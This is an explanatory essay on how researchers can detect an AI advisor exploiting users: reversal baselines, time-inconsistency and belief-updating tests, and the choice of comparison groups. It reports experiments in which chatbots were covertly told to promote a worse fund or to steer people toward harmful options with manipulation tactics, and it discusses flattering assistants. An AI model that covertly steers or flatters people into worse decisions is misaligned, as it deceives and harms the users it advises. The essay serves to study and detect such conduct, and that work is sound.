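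This trial suggests that the baseline reversal rate for a serious, well-explained decision can be close to a third within six months. Some of those reversals were probably sensible, since diabetes often gets worse and a patient who declined insulin in January may need it by June. The 12-point difference between the groups is less certain, because it was only just statistically significant and PANDAs was one of only two trials out of ten in the 2017 edition to find that aids helped people keep to their choice. Picking the trials with the most impressive results again selects the highest estimates, so the true difference is probably smaller.

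Other trials counted people who stopped taking a treatment, which can reflect forgetfulness rather than a reversal. In one trial in the 2017 edition, 59% of the better-informed patients were still following a treatment to prevent heart disease three months after starting it, compared with 34% after usual care, so 41% of the better-informed patients had stopped. In a trial of osteoporosis drugs, pharmacy records showed that every patient who had used an aid and chosen the drug took it on more than 80% of the prescribed days, compared with 74% of patients in usual care. A trial of diabetes drugs found slightly worse adherence with an aid. The drugs covered 97.5% of days for patients who had used the aid and 100% for the others.

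### Realistic job previews

Employers have tested balanced information too. A *realistic job preview* tells applicants about the unpleasant parts of a job as well as the attractive ones, through a brochure, a video or a talk with someone who does the work. The reversal here is a resignation, which undoes the action of taking the job. The comparison, ordinary recruiting, is also closer to biased advice than usual care is, because employers have a reason to make a job sound better than it is.

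Phillips (1998), in *Effects of realistic job previews on multiple organizational outcomes*, combined 40 studies and found that previews were associated with fewer resignations, lower initial expectations and slightly fewer applicants dropping out during recruitment. In a field experiment at a large bank, 164 newly recruited tellers received a preview from a serving teller, a brochure or no preview. Substantially fewer of those who had talked to a teller left within two or three months. The brochure made no significant difference, so the resignation rate after honest information may depend on how people received it as well as on its content.

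Phillips found that previews reduced the number of applicants who dropped out during recruitment. This is evidence against the most obvious explanation, that previews work mainly by leading unsuitable applicants to withdraw. The bank experiment didn't support this explanation either. However, QIC-WD, an American centre that studies staffing in child welfare, warns that previews make employers less attractive to applicants and suggests that employers with too few applicants could give the preview after hiring.

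Previews may also prevent reversals by reducing disappointment. A person who accepts the best of several job offers has probably overestimated it, for the same reason that the saver overestimated her plan. A frank account of the evening shifts lowers her estimate before she starts. She may still take the job, but she is less likely to feel let down in the second month. In that case, the preview prevents reversals without improving the match between people and jobs.

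### Why there is no universal baseline

In trials of balanced information, reversal rates vary too much between decisions to give a single rate for all advice. About a third of patients changed their minds about insulin within six months, while everyone in the osteoporosis group kept taking the drug. Regret also varies between decisions. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* reports an average regret score of 28.8 for respondents' most difficult treatment decision, and 41.2 when that decision was whether to stop treatment. Both are far above the 15.6 for usual care in the decision-aid trials, although part of the gap must come from asking about people's hardest decision.

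A baseline also depends on the period. Suppose we follow the savers for a year instead of 90 days, with the same adviser and the same advice. By then, 90% of the people with unsuitable plans might have noticed, and if circumstances continue to cause 5% of savers to switch each quarter, about 18.5% will have switched for that reason. Even if choice noise adds no further switches, the total reversal rate is about 36%, or 32% if we allow for people with more than one reason to switch.

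The cost of switching matters just as much. If leaving a plan costs £100, perhaps only 40% of people who discover that their plan is unsuitable will switch, which reduces that part of the baseline from 6% to 3%. Switches from choice noise might fall from 7% to 1%, because someone who likes two plans about equally has little reason to pay to switch. Changed circumstances might still cause 4% to switch, since a person who has lost her income may need the money whatever the fee, so the baseline would be 8%. By contrast, the more truthful assistant in Liang and colleagues' experiment had a return rate of 23% when buyers could return an item within minutes.

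A baseline from the wrong setting can therefore lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose 12% of an assistant's users leave a plan that charges the £100 fee. This is below the 18% baseline for free switching, so the assistant would seem to do better than an unbiased adviser. But the correct baseline for plans with the fee is 8%, so the assistant has 4 percentage points of excess reversals.

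## Can the pattern of reversals alone prove exploitation?

Without a trustworthy baseline, a critic of the savings assistant might look at the direction of the switches. Suppose that 230 of the 240 savers switched from an easy-access plan, which allows withdrawals at any time, to a fixed plan that pays more, and only 10 switched the other way. Choice noise alone would produce about 120 switches each way, because it causes switches equally often in both directions. Something probably changed between the two choices. The savers may have recovered from flattery or pressure, but they may also have learned something that the critic can't see.

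### Fruit in advance, chocolate on the day

Economists face the same difficulty with people who abandon their own plans. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam. Each person chose between fruit and an unhealthy snack, such as crisps, for delivery in a week. When the researchers returned, they asked again without mentioning the first choice and gave each person whatever they now wanted.

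About half of the participants chose fruit in advance, but slightly under a fifth chose it on the day. Almost all the reversals, meaning replaced choices here, were from fruit to an unhealthy snack. About 70 of the roughly 100 people who had chosen fruit made that switch, while about five of the others switched to fruit.

Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to *time inconsistency*, in which a person's ranking of two options changes only because consumption is closer. In their numerical example, a healthy option is worth 25 at first and 200 later, while an unhealthy one is worth 100 at each time. Suppose someone counts later benefits at half their value. On the day, she values the healthy option at 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one at 100 + 50 = 150, so she prefers the unhealthy one. A week earlier, all the benefits lie in the future, so she halves them all and prefers the healthy option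 by 112.5 to 100.

Another possibility is that people failed to foresee how hungry they would be. The researchers varied hunger by visiting either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. Of the people who had chosen fruit, 82% switched if they were hungry on the day, compared with 62% to 69% if they had just eaten. But nine of the 11 people who chose fruit while hungry and were hungry again a week later also switched. They could have consulted their appetite when they first chose, so there is good reason to doubt that unforeseen hunger explains all the switching. However, time of day is only a rough guide to appetite because it doesn't account for a heavy lunch or a bad afternoon.

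### How a consistent person could switch

*Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, working paper 2021, journal version 2026) shows that time-consistent people could have made nearly the same choices. Strack and Taubinsky call a person *time-consistent* if she knows how likely each future situation is, chooses in advance the option that is best on average, and values the options in each situation as she expected to.

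In their example, there is a 20% chance that a person will feel gorged on the day and crave something healthy, in which case the healthy snack is better for her by 5 units. There is an 80% chance that she will feel normal, and then the unhealthy snack is better by 1. On average, the healthy snack is ahead:

(0.2 × 5) − (0.8 × 1) = 0.2

So she is right to choose it in advance. But there is an 80% chance that she will want to switch when the day comes, and she will be right to do so.

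To match the Amsterdam results, suppose that 62% of people already know in advance how they will feel and 38% don't. Everyone in the second group chooses the healthy snack, as do a fifth of the first group, so about 50% choose it in advance. On the day, 20% want it. About 30% of all participants switch from healthy to unhealthy, and nobody switches the other way. (The working paper puts the first figure at 38%, but a fifth of the people who chose without knowing would keep the healthy snack.)

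The example works because choices show which option a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose a share s of people still prefer their first choice later. That choice could have been right for everyone in advance if its advantage when it is better is more than (1 − s)/s times its disadvantage when it is worse. With s = 0.2, this ratio must exceed 4, and the example uses 5. With s = 0.01, it must exceed 99. Many people would find that implausible for snacks, but it is not absurd for insurance, which most buyers never claim on.

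### When a researcher can rule out consistency

Strack and Taubinsky generalise this to *single-peaked* preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be ordered so that, of any three, the middle one is never the worst. For example, a saver with such preferences whose favourite monthly contribution is £100 will like £150 less and £200 less still. A saver who would be happy with £50 or £200 but dislikes everything in between does not have single-peaked preferences. With only two options, preferences are always single-peaked.

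If a researcher knows how a person first ranked all the options, and her later preferences are single-peaked, he can reject time consistency only if she *always* later reverses her ranking of some pair of options. For example, a saver who planned to put away £100 a month would have to want to save more in every situation she might later face, or less in every one. If there is any chance that she will keep to £100, the researcher can't rule out that she was consistent. Strack and Taubinsky reach this conclusion even though they assume he knows exactly how often she would make each later choice, which he couldn't learn from a real study. They know of no experiment of this type whose results meet the condition.

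A researcher can do only slightly better when preferences are not single-peaked. Adding assumptions about how people value things doesn't necessarily help either. In another of their examples, a person plans to split a task evenly between two dates, but when the first date arrives, she does 45% of it on average. Economists measure her bias toward the present with β, the weight she gives to later effort relative to immediate effort. If β is below 1, she tends to put work off. With the same data and the same formula for how much she dislikes effort, β can range from 0.56 to 1.53, depending on what the researcher assumes she learned between the two choices. The same behaviour could therefore come from someone who puts work off or from someone who leans toward doing it early.

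This would matter less if unobserved information played only a small part in real revisions. In that case, the people who switch toward unhealthy food on one occasion should mostly be the same people who do so on another. Strack and Taubinsky cite a food-delivery experiment by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger in which the correlations between switching on different occasions were only 0.2 to 0.33. Stable differences between people would then explain about 4% to 11% of the variation in switching. The rest could come from passing moods, new information or choice noise.

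Lopsided revisions can still be useful evidence. Strack and Taubinsky point out that most published studies find people switching toward immediate pleasure, which they think is unlikely to be a coincidence. Their result is about what a researcher can prove from revisions alone, and he may still reasonably find one explanation more likely than another.

### From inconsistency to exploitation

Time inconsistency is different from exploitation. Nobody advised the Amsterdam employees, so any inconsistency in their choices arose without an exploiter. And a saver who chose a plan because an adviser hurried her may have stable preferences even so. The theorem therefore doesn't directly show that exploitation is impossible to detect. But detecting exploitation faces the same obstacle, because researchers see people's choices but not the information they received in between.

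Exploitation often works by causing people to misjudge the future, for example through excessive optimism. Strack and Taubinsky count such errors as violations of their standard of consistency, and they conclude that revisions can't identify them either.

For example, suppose that the easy-access plan is worth £500 more than the fixed plan to a saver who loses her job, and £100 less to one who keeps it. If each saver has a 20% risk of losing her job, the easy-access plan is better by £20 on average, so an unbiased adviser recommends it. Within 90 days, each saver learns whether her job is safe, and the 80% who keep their jobs have a reason to move to the fixed plan.

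Now suppose the risk of job loss is only 10%. The fixed plan is better by £40 on average, but an assistant plays on savers' fear of unemployment until they choose easy access. This time, 90% later have a reason to switch. In both cases, every switch is from easy access to the fixed plan, so the direction of the switches doesn't distinguish the honest adviser from the exploitative assistant. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know the true risk of job loss, which the switches don't show, although their dates might narrow the possibilities.

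Even if every saver reversed their decision, that would not prove exploitation. The theorem assumes that each person's later situation is independent of the others', but savers often receive the same news. If the provider unexpectedly doubled the fee on the easy-access plan, everyone might leave it, whatever the assistant had said.

### Putting a price on the options

Strack and Taubinsky also describe a way around the problem by measuring how strongly people prefer an option in terms of something whose value to them doesn't change. In the snack example, a researcher could ask people, both in advance and on the day, how much they would pay for the snack they prefer, with payment due on the same date after the snack in both cases. If a dollar is worth the same to someone whether or not she is hungry, a consistent person's price in advance must equal the average of her later prices.

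Suppose people would pay $1 in advance to have a healthy snack instead of an unhealthy one. On the day, 20% would pay $5 for the healthy snack and 80% would pay $1 for the unhealthy one. The average price for the healthy snack is then (0.2 × $5) − (0.8 × $1) = $0.20. Since this is less than $1, these people are not time-consistent. If they had offered 20 cents in advance, the same later choices would have been consistent, even though 80% of people would still have switched.

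The method works best for small sums and for choices that don't affect how much people need money. Savings plans are harder. A saver who loses her job may need the easy-access plan more, but she also needs each pound more, so the value of the money used as the measure changes along with the value of the plan. Strack and Taubinsky give a similar warning about large sums when people's incomes may change. An alternative is to measure the options' value in something far enough in the future that no news in the meantime is likely to affect its value, such as an hour of work due in a year.

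A fall in the price a saver would pay still wouldn't identify an exploiter. The honest adviser in the earlier example compared three savings plans, each worth £500, and recommended the one with the highest estimate. A saver who trusted the estimates would have paid about £85 on average to have that plan instead of the runner-up, and nothing once she learned that both earned the same. Such a fall can show that savers overvalued the recommended plan, but either flattery or unadjusted honest estimates can cause that.

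### Testing beliefs instead of choices

Another approach is to ask people repeatedly how likely something is, such as that their plan will suit them. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows how to test such a series of beliefs without knowing what information people received.

The test relies on a property of *Bayesians*, people who revise their beliefs according to the rules of probability. A Bayesian can't expect her belief to rise or to fall on average, because if she did, she should already have changed it. It follows that she shouldn't keep changing her mind substantially without becoming more certain. If π(t) is her belief at time t, between 0 and 1, the test measures movement as the sum of her squared changes in belief and uncertainty as π(t)(1 − π(t)). For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty:

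E[Σ(π(t+1) − π(t))²] = E[π(0)(1 − π(0)) − π(T)(1 − π(T))]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen, and T is the final time. To see why this holds, consider a single step, where movement minus the reduction in uncertainty simplifies to (2π(t) − 1)(π(t) − π(t+1)). The first factor is already known at time t, and the second averages zero for a Bayesian, so the product averages zero.

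Suppose a saver is 80% sure that her plan suits her, and she then finds out for certain. Her uncertainty falls from 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to zero. There is an 80% chance that her belief rises to 1, a squared change of 0.04, and a 20% chance that it falls to 0, a squared change of 0.64. Expected movement is therefore:

(0.8 × 0.04) + (0.2 × 0.64) = 0.16

The total is the same if the information arrives in stages. Suppose a first bank statement has a 75% chance of moving her belief to 0.9 and a 25% chance of moving it to 0.5, and she learns the truth later. Expected movement is 0.03 in the first stage and 0.13 in the second, for the same total of 0.16. This is an advantage over studying choices, where the conclusion depends on what people learned and when.

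Only extreme movement can reject the Bayesian standard for one person. Movement can't be negative, so if it averages 0.16, it can reach 3.2 at most 5% of the time. A swing from 0.8 to 0.4 adds 0.16, so the saver would need 20 swings of that size to reach 3.2. A sharper bound in the paper reduces this to about 14 swings. Researchers therefore pool many series of beliefs, usually from many people.

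### What the test finds in real forecasts

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. Forecasters whose beliefs moved too much on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests that excess movement is partly a stable trait.

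Careless reporting can also create excess movement, because random errors add to the swings without making anyone more certain. Augenblick and Rabin simulated reporting errors in which 95% of the reports from someone with a true belief of 0.5 fell within a range 0.2 wide. These errors raised movement by only about 8%. Explaining the forecasters' 20% would require a range almost 0.5 wide, which the researchers consider unreasonable for reporting error.

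The researchers found smaller departures elsewhere. An algorithm's estimates of baseball teams' chances of winning during a game moved slightly too little. In a large sports-betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal on average after the researchers removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise. But the market overreacted early in the events and underreacted later, so near-equality on average doesn't show that beliefs were sound throughout.

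### Why excess movement doesn't identify a culprit

Several errors in reasoning, such as overreacting to new information or neglecting what one already knew, produce excess movement. For example, a person who thinks something is 20% likely and then sees evidence favouring it by four to one should end up at 50%. If she gives her earlier belief too little weight, she may end up at 67%. Underreacting to new information produces too little movement.

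People make these errors when nobody is trying to influence them. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports an experiment in which 500 people started with two equally likely possibilities and received signals whose reliability the researchers controlled. They reacted too strongly to signals that were right less than 60% of the time, treating the weakest as about twice as strong as they were, and too little to signals that were right at least two-thirds of the time. The paper reports a similar pattern in sports betting and stock option prices, which moved too much long before an outcome, when news tends to reveal little about it, and generally too little or about the right amount shortly before it.

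Savers also receive a lot of weak information, such as a month's return or a newspaper headline, that reveals little about whether a plan will suit them for twenty years. If they overreact to such news, their beliefs will move too much even after unbiased advice. To blame the assistant for excess movement, a researcher would have to show that it was greater than in a comparison arm that received unbiased advice.

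An adviser's overconfidence can also cause excess movement. Suppose savers are 80% sure after talking to the assistant that their plans suit them, but only half of the plans do, and everyone eventually learns the truth. Average movement is then (0.5 × 0.04) + (0.5 × 0.64) = 0.34, more than twice the 0.16 expected if their 80% confidence were accurate. The result would be the same whether the assistant flattered them into confidence or honestly overestimated the plans it recommended.

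The test can also miss exploitation. Suppose a saver thinks there is a 50% chance that a plan suits her, and flattery raises her belief to 80%. Movement is 0.3² = 0.09, and her uncertainty also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. The two are always equal for a step that starts at 50%. If the flattery later wears off and she returns to 50%, total movement rises to 0.18 while her uncertainty goes back up to 0.25, so the excess appears only when she recovers. If she stays at 80% and never learns whether the plan suits her, no excess appears.

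## Which comparison group gives the right baseline?

A researcher who suspects the savings assistant needs a *comparison arm*, a randomly assigned group that gets different advice or none, because neither the direction of savers' switches nor the movement of their beliefs can identify an exploiter. Subtracting this group's reversal rate from the rate among the assistant's users gives the *excess reversals*. Ideally, savers in the comparison arm would discuss the same plans with an unbiased adviser and then face the same cost of switching. Nobody can supply a perfectly unbiased adviser, so researchers use substitutes, each of which measures something slightly different.

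| Comparison arm | What it removes | What it leaves in or adds | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | All advice, helpful or harmful | Choice noise, changed circumstances, and mistakes that honest advice would have prevented | The total effect of having this adviser |
| Unrelated conversation | Advice about the decision | Time spent with a friendly chatbot, and any advice it gives on the other subject | The effect of discussing this decision instead of something else |
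| Plain written information | Conversation, tailoring and persuasion | The facts, with any slant in their presentation | What the conversation adds to the facts |
| The same AI, instructed to be neutral | The hidden goal or the flattery | The model's own errors and leanings | The effect of the hidden goal or the flattery |
| A human adviser | The AI | Human errors, commissions and personal trust | The effect of replacing human advice with AI advice |

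### No advice

An arm without advice shows how people choose on their own, which may be worse than how they would choose after honest advice. In the savings example, the unbiased adviser recommends an unsuitable plan to 15% of savers, and the baseline switching rate is 18%. Suppose 25% would pick an unsuitable plan on their own. If they notice and act at the same rates as before, 10% switch because their plan is unsuitable, and another 12% switch because of circumstances or choice noise. The baseline is then 22%, and the 24% who switched after talking to the assistant exceed it by only 2 percentage points instead of 6.

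The smaller difference is also much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 720 people in each arm. For a 2-point difference, she needs about 6,900.

How badly people choose without advice depends on the decision. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested this in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* with an online savings plan. Participants first decided how much of a regular income of 100 units to invest. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units per payment and 3% of the final value.

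A 50-unit payment into the fund with the 9% fee is worth 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 units after fees, before any growth. The same payment into the fund with the 3% fee is worth 44 × 0.97 = 42.7 units. For a 100-unit payment, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2, so the fund with the 3% fee is better. The ranking changes at about 67 units and doesn't depend on how the index performs. Every participant's choice therefore had a right answer, whatever their attitude to risk.

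Of the 300 people who chose without advice, 63.7% picked the better fund. Another 600 talked to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers presented it as a neutral adviser but secretly told it to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. When it promoted the better fund, 87.2% chose that fund. When it promoted the worse one, 34.4% chose the better fund.

Compared with no advice, promoting the worse fund reduced good choices by 29.3 percentage points. But an honest chatbot would have recommended the better fund. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model to identify the better fund without promoting either, and it was right in 99% of 1,000 cases. The people to whom it promoted the better fund are therefore a rough substitute for people with an honest adviser, although an honest chatbot might have argued less forcefully. Compared with this group, the reduction is 52.8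 points, nearly double the first estimate.

The study measured a single choice in a session that took a median of 14 minutes, and did not check later whether people kept their fund. If, as in the savings example, half of the people with the worse fund find out and 80% of those switch, then 14.5% of the group that got no advice would switch, compared with 5.1% of the group for whom the chatbot promoted the better fund and 26.2% of the group for whom it promoted the worse one. The excess from promoting the worse fund would be about 12 points compared with no advice and about 21 points compared with promoting the better fund.

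Using the no-advice arm as the baseline can also make a vulnerable group look resistant. Without advice, 87.7% of people who invested at least 67 units picked the better fund, perhaps because they looked for the lower management fee, compared with only 28.1% of people who invested less. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, good choices fell by 39 percentage points among the larger investors and by 12 among the smaller ones. The 12-point drop doesn't show that the smaller investors were harder to mislead, because most of them would have chosen the worse fund anyway, which left the chatbot fewer choices to change.

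Greubel and colleagues also ran the treatments on different days. They randomly assigned which fund the chatbot promoted, but not who received a chatbot. The 52.8-point difference is therefore between randomly assigned groups, while the 29.3-point difference relies on the assumption that people recruited on different days were alike. Adjusting for measured differences between the groups barely changed the second estimate, to 30.2 points, but the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways.

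### A conversation about something else

Talking to a friendly chatbot may affect people whatever the subject, so a researcher can give the comparison group an unrelated conversation. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that did this with 2,302 people for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, each participant talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while about a ninth, chosen at random, discussed a hobby.

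Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The difference is 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 22. Without the hobby group for comparison, a short conversation would seem to have changed what three-quarters of people did.

Even the 16 points don't measure how many people acted because of the advice. The hobby chatbot also gave advice, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, so the trial compared advice on personal problems with advice on hobbies. Trying a new board game is easier than confronting a manager. And someone who went to bed earlier after the chatbot recommended it may already have been planning to. To find out, a researcher could have the chatbot write suggestions for everyone but show them to only half the participants. Weeks later, she could ask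 both halves whether they had done what was suggested for them, without mentioning where the ideas came from.

The trial measured whether people followed advice, not whether they later reversed what they had done. Someone who applied for a job on the chatbot's advice and withdrew a week later could truthfully say that she had followed it. Even if researchers had counted reversals, the two groups would be harder to compare because they followed advice at different rates. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and 20% of those who follow advice later reverse. There would be about 151 reversals among people who discussed a problem and 119 in the hobby group. The reversal rate would be about 3 percentage points higher in the first group if we count everyone assigned to each group, but the same in both if we count only people who followed advice.

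Counting everyone preserves the benefit of random assignment. If only the people who acted are counted, the groups are no longer comparable, because one may include more people who were unsure and acted only after encouragement. But when everyone is counted, the 3-point difference could arise just because more people acted, so a researcher should report the rates both among everyone and among those who acted. This problem doesn't arise with the savers, because they all picked a plan.

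The hobby group was more useful for interpreting the trial's results on well-being. Luettgau and colleagues found that people who followed advice felt better afterwards than people who didn't, whether the advice was about a personal problem or a hobby. The difference may therefore not show that the advice about problems helped. One explanation is that people who are ready to make changes are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Immediately after the conversation, the hobby group also felt slightly better than the people who had discussed a problem, although this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. An unrelated conversation can therefore have its own effects, which matters if researchers count reversals within hours.

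The results may not apply to current chatbots, since the trial used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers also added a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, so the trial provides little evidence about what people do after harmful advice.

### Plain written information

A comparison group can get the facts from a leaflet or web page, without a conversation. The no-advice group in the savings-plan experiment also fits this description, because its members saw both funds' fees. More than a third of them still chose the worse fund. When a decision requires a calculation, people given only the facts choose less well than they would with an honest adviser.

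Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can also ask a saver whether she will need her money next year. Asking may prevent some unsuitable choices while the chatbot's flattery causes others, and a comparison with a leaflet gives only the net effect. If the flattery caused as many reversals as the questions prevented, the chatbot would have the same reversal rate as the leaflet despite exploiting people.

To detect the effect of a slant, a researcher must give the comparison group balanced information. The slanted cards in the experiment by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues could not reveal this effect, because subtracting one group's result from the other's removes any effect of a slant that both groups share. A comparison with balanced cards would show the combined effect of the slant and the conversation.

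### The same AI, instructed to be neutral

The comparison group closest to the ideal uses the same AI without the hidden goal or flattery. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of GPT-4o in an experiment with 233 people. They told one version to give unbiased help, gave another a hidden goal of steering people toward a harmful option, and gave a third the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics.

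Participants imagined situations such as buying a fitness tracker on a budget. They rated four options on a ten-point scale, talked to the AI for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. One option suited the imagined buyer, while the others had faults, such as a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget.

In the purchase scenarios, people shifted to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases after talking to the version with only a hidden goal, 59.6% after talking to the version with tactics, and 28.3% after talking to the neutral version. If the researchers had only compared ratings before and after the conversation, they might have blamed the hidden goal for the full 61.4%. Subtracting the neutral version's rate leaves 33.1 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% instead, which would make the difference 26.5 points.

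With the neutral version, 28.3% of people moved to a harmful option and 31.7% moved to the best one. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the underlying model may have influenced people even without a hidden goal. If so, the 33.1-point difference understates the hidden goal's effect compared with unbiased advice. But some people may also have switched at random, and subtracting the neutral version's rate correctly removes those switches. A group that rated the options twice without talking to an AI would help separate these explanations.

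The neutral version did better in scenarios about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. With the neutral version, 12.8% of cases shifted to a harmful option, compared with 42.3% for the version with only a hidden goal. A neutral instruction may therefore work better for some kinds of decisions than for others.

These shifts are changes from people's first opinions to their opinions after advice. The study didn't follow people up to look for later reversals of the advised decisions. The researchers told participants the best options as soon as the study ended, which protected them from being misled but also meant that nobody could observe who would have changed their mind unaided.

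Instructions can also change an AI in ways that researchers don't intend. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. The model received summaries of earlier conversations for one randomly assigned group, a summary of each person's survey answers for another, and no personal information for the control group.

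On the first day, when the model had no earlier conversations to draw on, people in the memory group were still less inclined to take its advice than people in the control group, by about 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that the instructions on how to personalise replies may explain this. Similarly, telling a savings assistant to be neutral might make its replies longer or more hesitant, and that could change how often people reverse their decisions.

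The researchers also asked participants about regret after the fifth session. Neither personalised group regretted their decisions or the information they had shared significantly more than the control group did. This evidence is more recent than the GPT-4o trial's and comes from repeated conversations, but it concerns personalisation, and the researchers didn't design any version to exploit people. Five days is also too short for many consequences to appear.

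A researcher should test a neutral arm's advice before using it, because the label alone is not enough. The savings-plan researchers called their chatbot neutral because of how they introduced it, although its instructions always favoured a fund. If a decision has a right answer, she can check how often the arm recommends the best option, as those researchers did when they tested their chatbot without a fund to promote. If there is no right answer, she can run the calibration test separately for plans with and without a commission. She should also compare the length and tone of the neutral arm's replies with those of the suspect version.

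### A human adviser

Human advice can be a poor baseline for measuring exploitation by a chatbot, because human advisers may also gain from what they recommend. This is true even for a bank that is replacing its advisers with a chatbot, where human advice is the obvious comparison.

Greubel and colleagues paid human advisers £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the researchers had assigned them to promote. When untrained advisers promoted the worse fund, 48.8% of investors still picked the better one. The figure was 38.4% with people who said they worked as financial advisers and 34.8% across both chatbot treatments. The last two figures were not significantly different, so a researcher who used the professionals as the baseline could conclude that a chatbot steering most people into the worse fund did little harm. However, the professional group had only 200 investors, so the true difference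 between professionals and chatbots could be larger.

These commissions were part of an experiment, but real advisers face similar incentives. Greubel and colleagues cite several studies of how such incentives affect advice, including one by Mullainathan and colleagues from 2012. In another, by Anagol and colleagues, insurance agents who earned commissions recommended unsuitable products when better ones were available. Advisers may also be sincerely wrong. Linnainmaa and colleagues found that some invest their own money in the same kinds of costly products they recommend.

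Researchers can instead pay human advisers for being right. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did this at a large German savings bank in autumn 2021. Bankers used an AI model that predicted whether borrowers would repay personal loans. Two of each banker's recommendations were chosen at random, and the banker earned €10 for each of those that was correct. The researchers then gave customers advice on ten loans, and the customers decided whether to invest in each loan before seeing the advice and again afterwards. The analysis covered 130 customers.

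Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker using the AI than when it came from the AI alone. Another group received the banker's advice without being told that AI was involved, and not knowing made no significant difference. Yang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the emotional reassurance of a person's involvement, rather than to a belief that the banker and the AI together gave better advice.

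People advised by a human can respond differently from people advised by an AI, even when the recommendations are the same. The difference can go either way, since the chatbot in the savings-plan experiment influenced people more than untrained human advisers did. That chatbot could answer questions and argue for its recommendation, while the AI at the German bank gave only a recommendation and a risk rating. Neither experiment followed people long enough to show whether more persuasive advice also leads to more reversals.

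People might also regret human and AI advice differently. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 people to imagine three decisions that turned out badly, such as buying a plane ticket at the wrong time. Each person read about advice from either an algorithm or an expert, which the character in the story had followed or rejected.

Average regret did not differ between advice from the algorithm and advice from the expert. Evidence that the effect of the source depended on whether the character had followed the advice was borderline (p = 0.049), and neither direct comparison was significant. When the character had followed bad advice, for example, regret averaged 4.10 out of 5 for the algorithm and 3.96 for the expert. The regret measure was also unreliable, because answers to questions meant to measure the same feeling were only weakly related. The study therefore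 doesn't show that people regret human and AI advice differently, but it is too imprecise to rule out a difference.

To test whether the source of a recommendation affects reversals, a researcher could have a banker and an AI approve the same written recommendation, then attribute it to the banker in one group and to the AI in the other. Any difference in reversals between the groups would come from the attributed source, not the recommendation itself.

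### Combining the arms

The best main comparison for measuring excess reversals is a neutral version of the same AI that has passed tests of its advice. The study should also include a no-advice group, because the tests may have missed faults in the neutral version. Suppose that 24% of savers switch plans after talking to the suspect assistant, 23% after talking to the neutral version, and 15% after no advice. The 1-point excess over the neutral version would look harmless even if both assistants shared the same problem, though both might instead be helping savers notice unsuitable plans. Checking how many savers in each group started with a suitable plan would help the researcher decide between these explanations.

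The arms should also differ only in the advice people get before choosing. If savers can return to the suspect assistant when they consider switching, it may talk them out of switching, which would lower the reversal rate. A researcher could randomise which assistant people consult before choosing and, separately, which one they consult afterwards. This requires four groups, but it would show whether the suspect assistant causes reversals, prevents them, or does both.

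Researchers also need to follow people who leave. A dissatisfied saver may delete the app and move her money to another bank, and the assistant's records would then miss her reversal. In the personalisation trial, just under 10% of people who completed the first session didn't complete all five, and in the UK trial about 5% didn't return. Neither trial found evidence that dropout differed between groups. If dropout did differ in the savings study, the group with the most reversals could appear to have the fewest.

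### When random assignment is impossible

Randomly assigning people to receive exploitative advice about their real savings would be wrong. But if an assistant already flatters its users, its provider can remove the flattery for a randomly chosen half. Nobody then gets worse advice than they would have anyway, and comparing the two halves still shows the effect of the flattery.

If researchers can't assign people to an adviser, they may be able to randomly assign invitations to use one. Suppose 60% of invited customers use the assistant and 21% switch plans, compared with 10% and 18% of the others. The invitation increased use by 50 percentage points and switching by 3. So among people who used the assistant because of the invitation, using it raised switching by 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 points. This assumes the invitation affects switching only through the assistant, which may be false if an email about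 savings makes people check their fees. The comparison is also usually with no advice, so it shares that arm's weaknesses.

Comparing users with non-users is risky without random assignment. In the UK trial, younger people and more experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow advice, as were people whose conversations contained more flattery. The last result doesn't show that flattery made them do so because, as Luettgau and colleagues warn, some people may both invite flattering replies and be more inclined to follow advice. The same problem affects a comparison of how long customers keep insurance policies bought from commission-paid sellers and from independent advisers. Customers who seek out an independent adviser may be wealthier or more patient, and might have kept any policy for longer.

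A study that follows the same people over time still needs a comparison group. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people felt closer to the model and found it more useful as the days passed, whether or not it was personalised. If researchers had studied only the personalised versions, they could have credited personalisation with changes that also occurred without it.

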